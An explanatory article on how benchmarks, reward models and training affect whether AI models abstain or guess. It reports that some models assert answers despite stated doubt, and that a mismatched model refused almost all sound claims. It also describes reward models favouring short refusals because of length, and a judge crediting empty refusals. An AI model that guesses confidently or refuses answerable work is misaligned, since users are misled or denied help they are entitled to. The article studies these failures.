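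Training models to reason through problems, often by rewarding correct final answers, made them less likely to abstain when they should. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In one family of models tested after successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this result, although the stages also differed in their data and methods.

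Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The models tested are older than today's best, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. A small Llama model classified which responses counted as abstaining. It was right on 88% of a human-checked sample, so its errors could account for small differences between models.

Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" broadly, so a model that identifies and asks for a missing detail, such as a dog's weight, gets the same credit as one that only says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own proposal. They call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

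Another objection is that guessing is sometimes useful. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises guessing, it argued that models should never make up facts but that attempts which might fail are worthwhile in tasks such as coding. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets on coding benchmarks too. Which approach is right depends on how the work is checked. A failed attempt does little harm if automatic tests catch it, but a user who can't read code may rely on a program that doesn't work.

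Models may also answer when they should abstain, despite a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions and let models abstain. A correct choice nominally earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored zero. The nine models still chose a wrong option 9.9% to 52.2% of the time, even though they were instructed to abstain if no option was right. This is the opposite of the error in Ling and colleagues' logic problems, where models abstained when they could have answered.

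Changing the penalty to half a point or 2 points made almost no difference. On questions that GPT-5-mini had consistently solved before the change, it chose a wrong option about 13% of the time at every penalty. This is a weak test of Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a correct answer earned 4 points, which makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 11% with the half-point penalty and above 33% with the 2-point penalty. A model that mistakenly thought an option was probably right would choose it at every penalty tested. RiskEval, an earlier test that Kim and Jung also cite, is stronger evidence for the objection because models in it often failed to abstain even when penalties were high.

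Clearer instructions helped more. When the instructions stated only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had consistently solved. Adding that there might be no correct option reduced this to 9%. A benchmark that states only a penalty may therefore partly measure whether the model works out what the penalty implies.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. This is the last row of the table for models A, B and C. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis' launch results for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figure from its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

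| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The range is wide even among the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol and still answered at least as many questions correctly. The rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October.

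A low rate alone doesn't make a model good. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's September list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that mostly declines to answer when it doesn't know. The number of wrong answers also depends on accuracy. A model with 67% accuracy and a 50% rate gives 16.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, slightly more than the 14 from a model with 30% accuracy and a 20% rate. But it also gives more than twice as many right answers.

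A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model was guessing, either. The model may have learned something false and be confident of it, like the survey respondents who firmly believed that the budget was balanced. A penalty can discourage guesses, but it can't prevent confident errors of this kind.

Some scoring has already moved toward what Kalai and colleagues recommend. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, model A would earn 6 of the 15 points, B would earn 9.4 and the silent model C would earn 5. B now beats A, but C is only one point behind A, which answers 60 questions correctly. An index that adds the two parts separately can therefore give substantial credit for silence.

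Fewer hallucinations can also improve a developer's ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gains on the previous version of the index to fewer hallucinations.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

A reward model affects training more directly than a benchmark does, and one trained on ordinary comparisons could easily discourage honest doubt. Suppose one answer gives confident but wrong drug advice, and another says that it can't tell and suggests asking a pharmacist. Raters who know the drugs prefer the second answer 90% of the time. Raters who don't know them see only the first answer as helpful, and prefer the second 20% of the time. If 40% of raters are uninformed, the honest answer wins 62% of comparisons, and its reward advantage is 0.49 instead of the 2.20 it would be if every rater were informed. If 60% are uninformed, the honest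 answer wins only 48%, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong advice and would train the model to hide its uncertainty.

Franzone and colleagues found that untrained language models and specialist reward models were poor at recognising when abstention was right. They tested both on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of paired answers to questions with accompanying documents. The models did only slightly better than chance overall, and most did worse on refusals and completeness than on conciseness. These near-chance results suggest unreliable scoring more than a consistent penalty for doubt. The results and WildBench's grading instructions are a reason for concern, but they don't show how human raters respond to expressed uncertainty.

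To train better reward models, a research team took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages. In half of the versions, one passage contained the evidence needed to answer, and in the other half the team removed that evidence. Four language models wrote answers. When the evidence was missing, the team ranked an abstention, such as "The context is insufficient", above any attempt to answer. When the evidence was present, they did the reverse, and ranked the attempts by support, then correctness, then completeness.

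At first, training on these pairs barely helped. The table shows how often Ministral-8B, a small open model, preferred the better answer on the legal test.

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs as first built | 61.9% |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

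Franzone and colleagues attribute the poor early result to length. A common way to score an answer is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A 10-token refusal averaging −1 per token scores −10, while a 100-token answer averaging −0.5 scores −50. The refusal scores higher because it is short, even though the longer answer's tokens are more likely on average. Real abstentions are usually shorter than answers, so a reward model that only favours short responses can appear to reward honesty. The team rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the length of good answers, and scored the legal test by the average log-probability per token instead of the total.

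The improvement of 25.6 percentage points is large, but the test had only 156 pairs and AI judges supplied the labels. The rewriting may also have given refusals a recognisable style. Some of the skill carried over to yes/no questions about US housing law, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The team tested only whether the reward model preferred the better answer, so it is unclear whether a chatbot trained with it would abstain at the right times.

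Other researchers reward the chatbot itself for abstaining. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, lists six such methods from 2025 and 2026, including TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation. These methods cover cases where a developer can check objectively that a question lacks a premise or that an answer is wrong. Yin's own experiment dealt with whether the evidence supports a causal claim, which is harder to check. Yin prompted a 14-billion-parameter model to act on an analysis, without asking it whether the analysis was sound.

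| Version of the model | Correctly refused flawed analyses | Wrongly refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| Trained to recognise weak evidence | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained with claims and answers mismatched | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model identified the specific flaw in each analysis, such as a missing group of people, and refused sound claims less often than before. Most of the gain probably came from imitating good examples, because that stage reached 100% before Yin added any reward. There were only 40 flawed analyses, and all but five of the 281 sound claims resembled the training data, so the model may make more mistakes on unfamiliar material.

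The mismatched version learned to refuse almost everything, usually for the wrong reasons. Even a modest rate of false refusals matters if most questions have good answers. If 950 of a chatbot's 1,000 questions are answerable, then at the untrained model's rate of 8.9% it would wrongly refuse about 85 of them, more than the 50 questions it should refuse. At 1.1%, it would wrongly refuse about 10.

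Too large a reward for "I don't know" can also make a model abstain too often. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, giving "I don't know" half a point instead of zero raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, so the model would withhold many answers that are probably right.

A developer can detect over-abstention by including answerable questions in the test, but the judge must also distinguish a justified refusal from an empty one. In Yin's experiment, the automatic judge that supplied the training reward rated 56.2% of the mismatched model's responses to the flawed analyses as correct. Two separate AI rating sessions, blinded to which version had written each response, put the figure at 5%.
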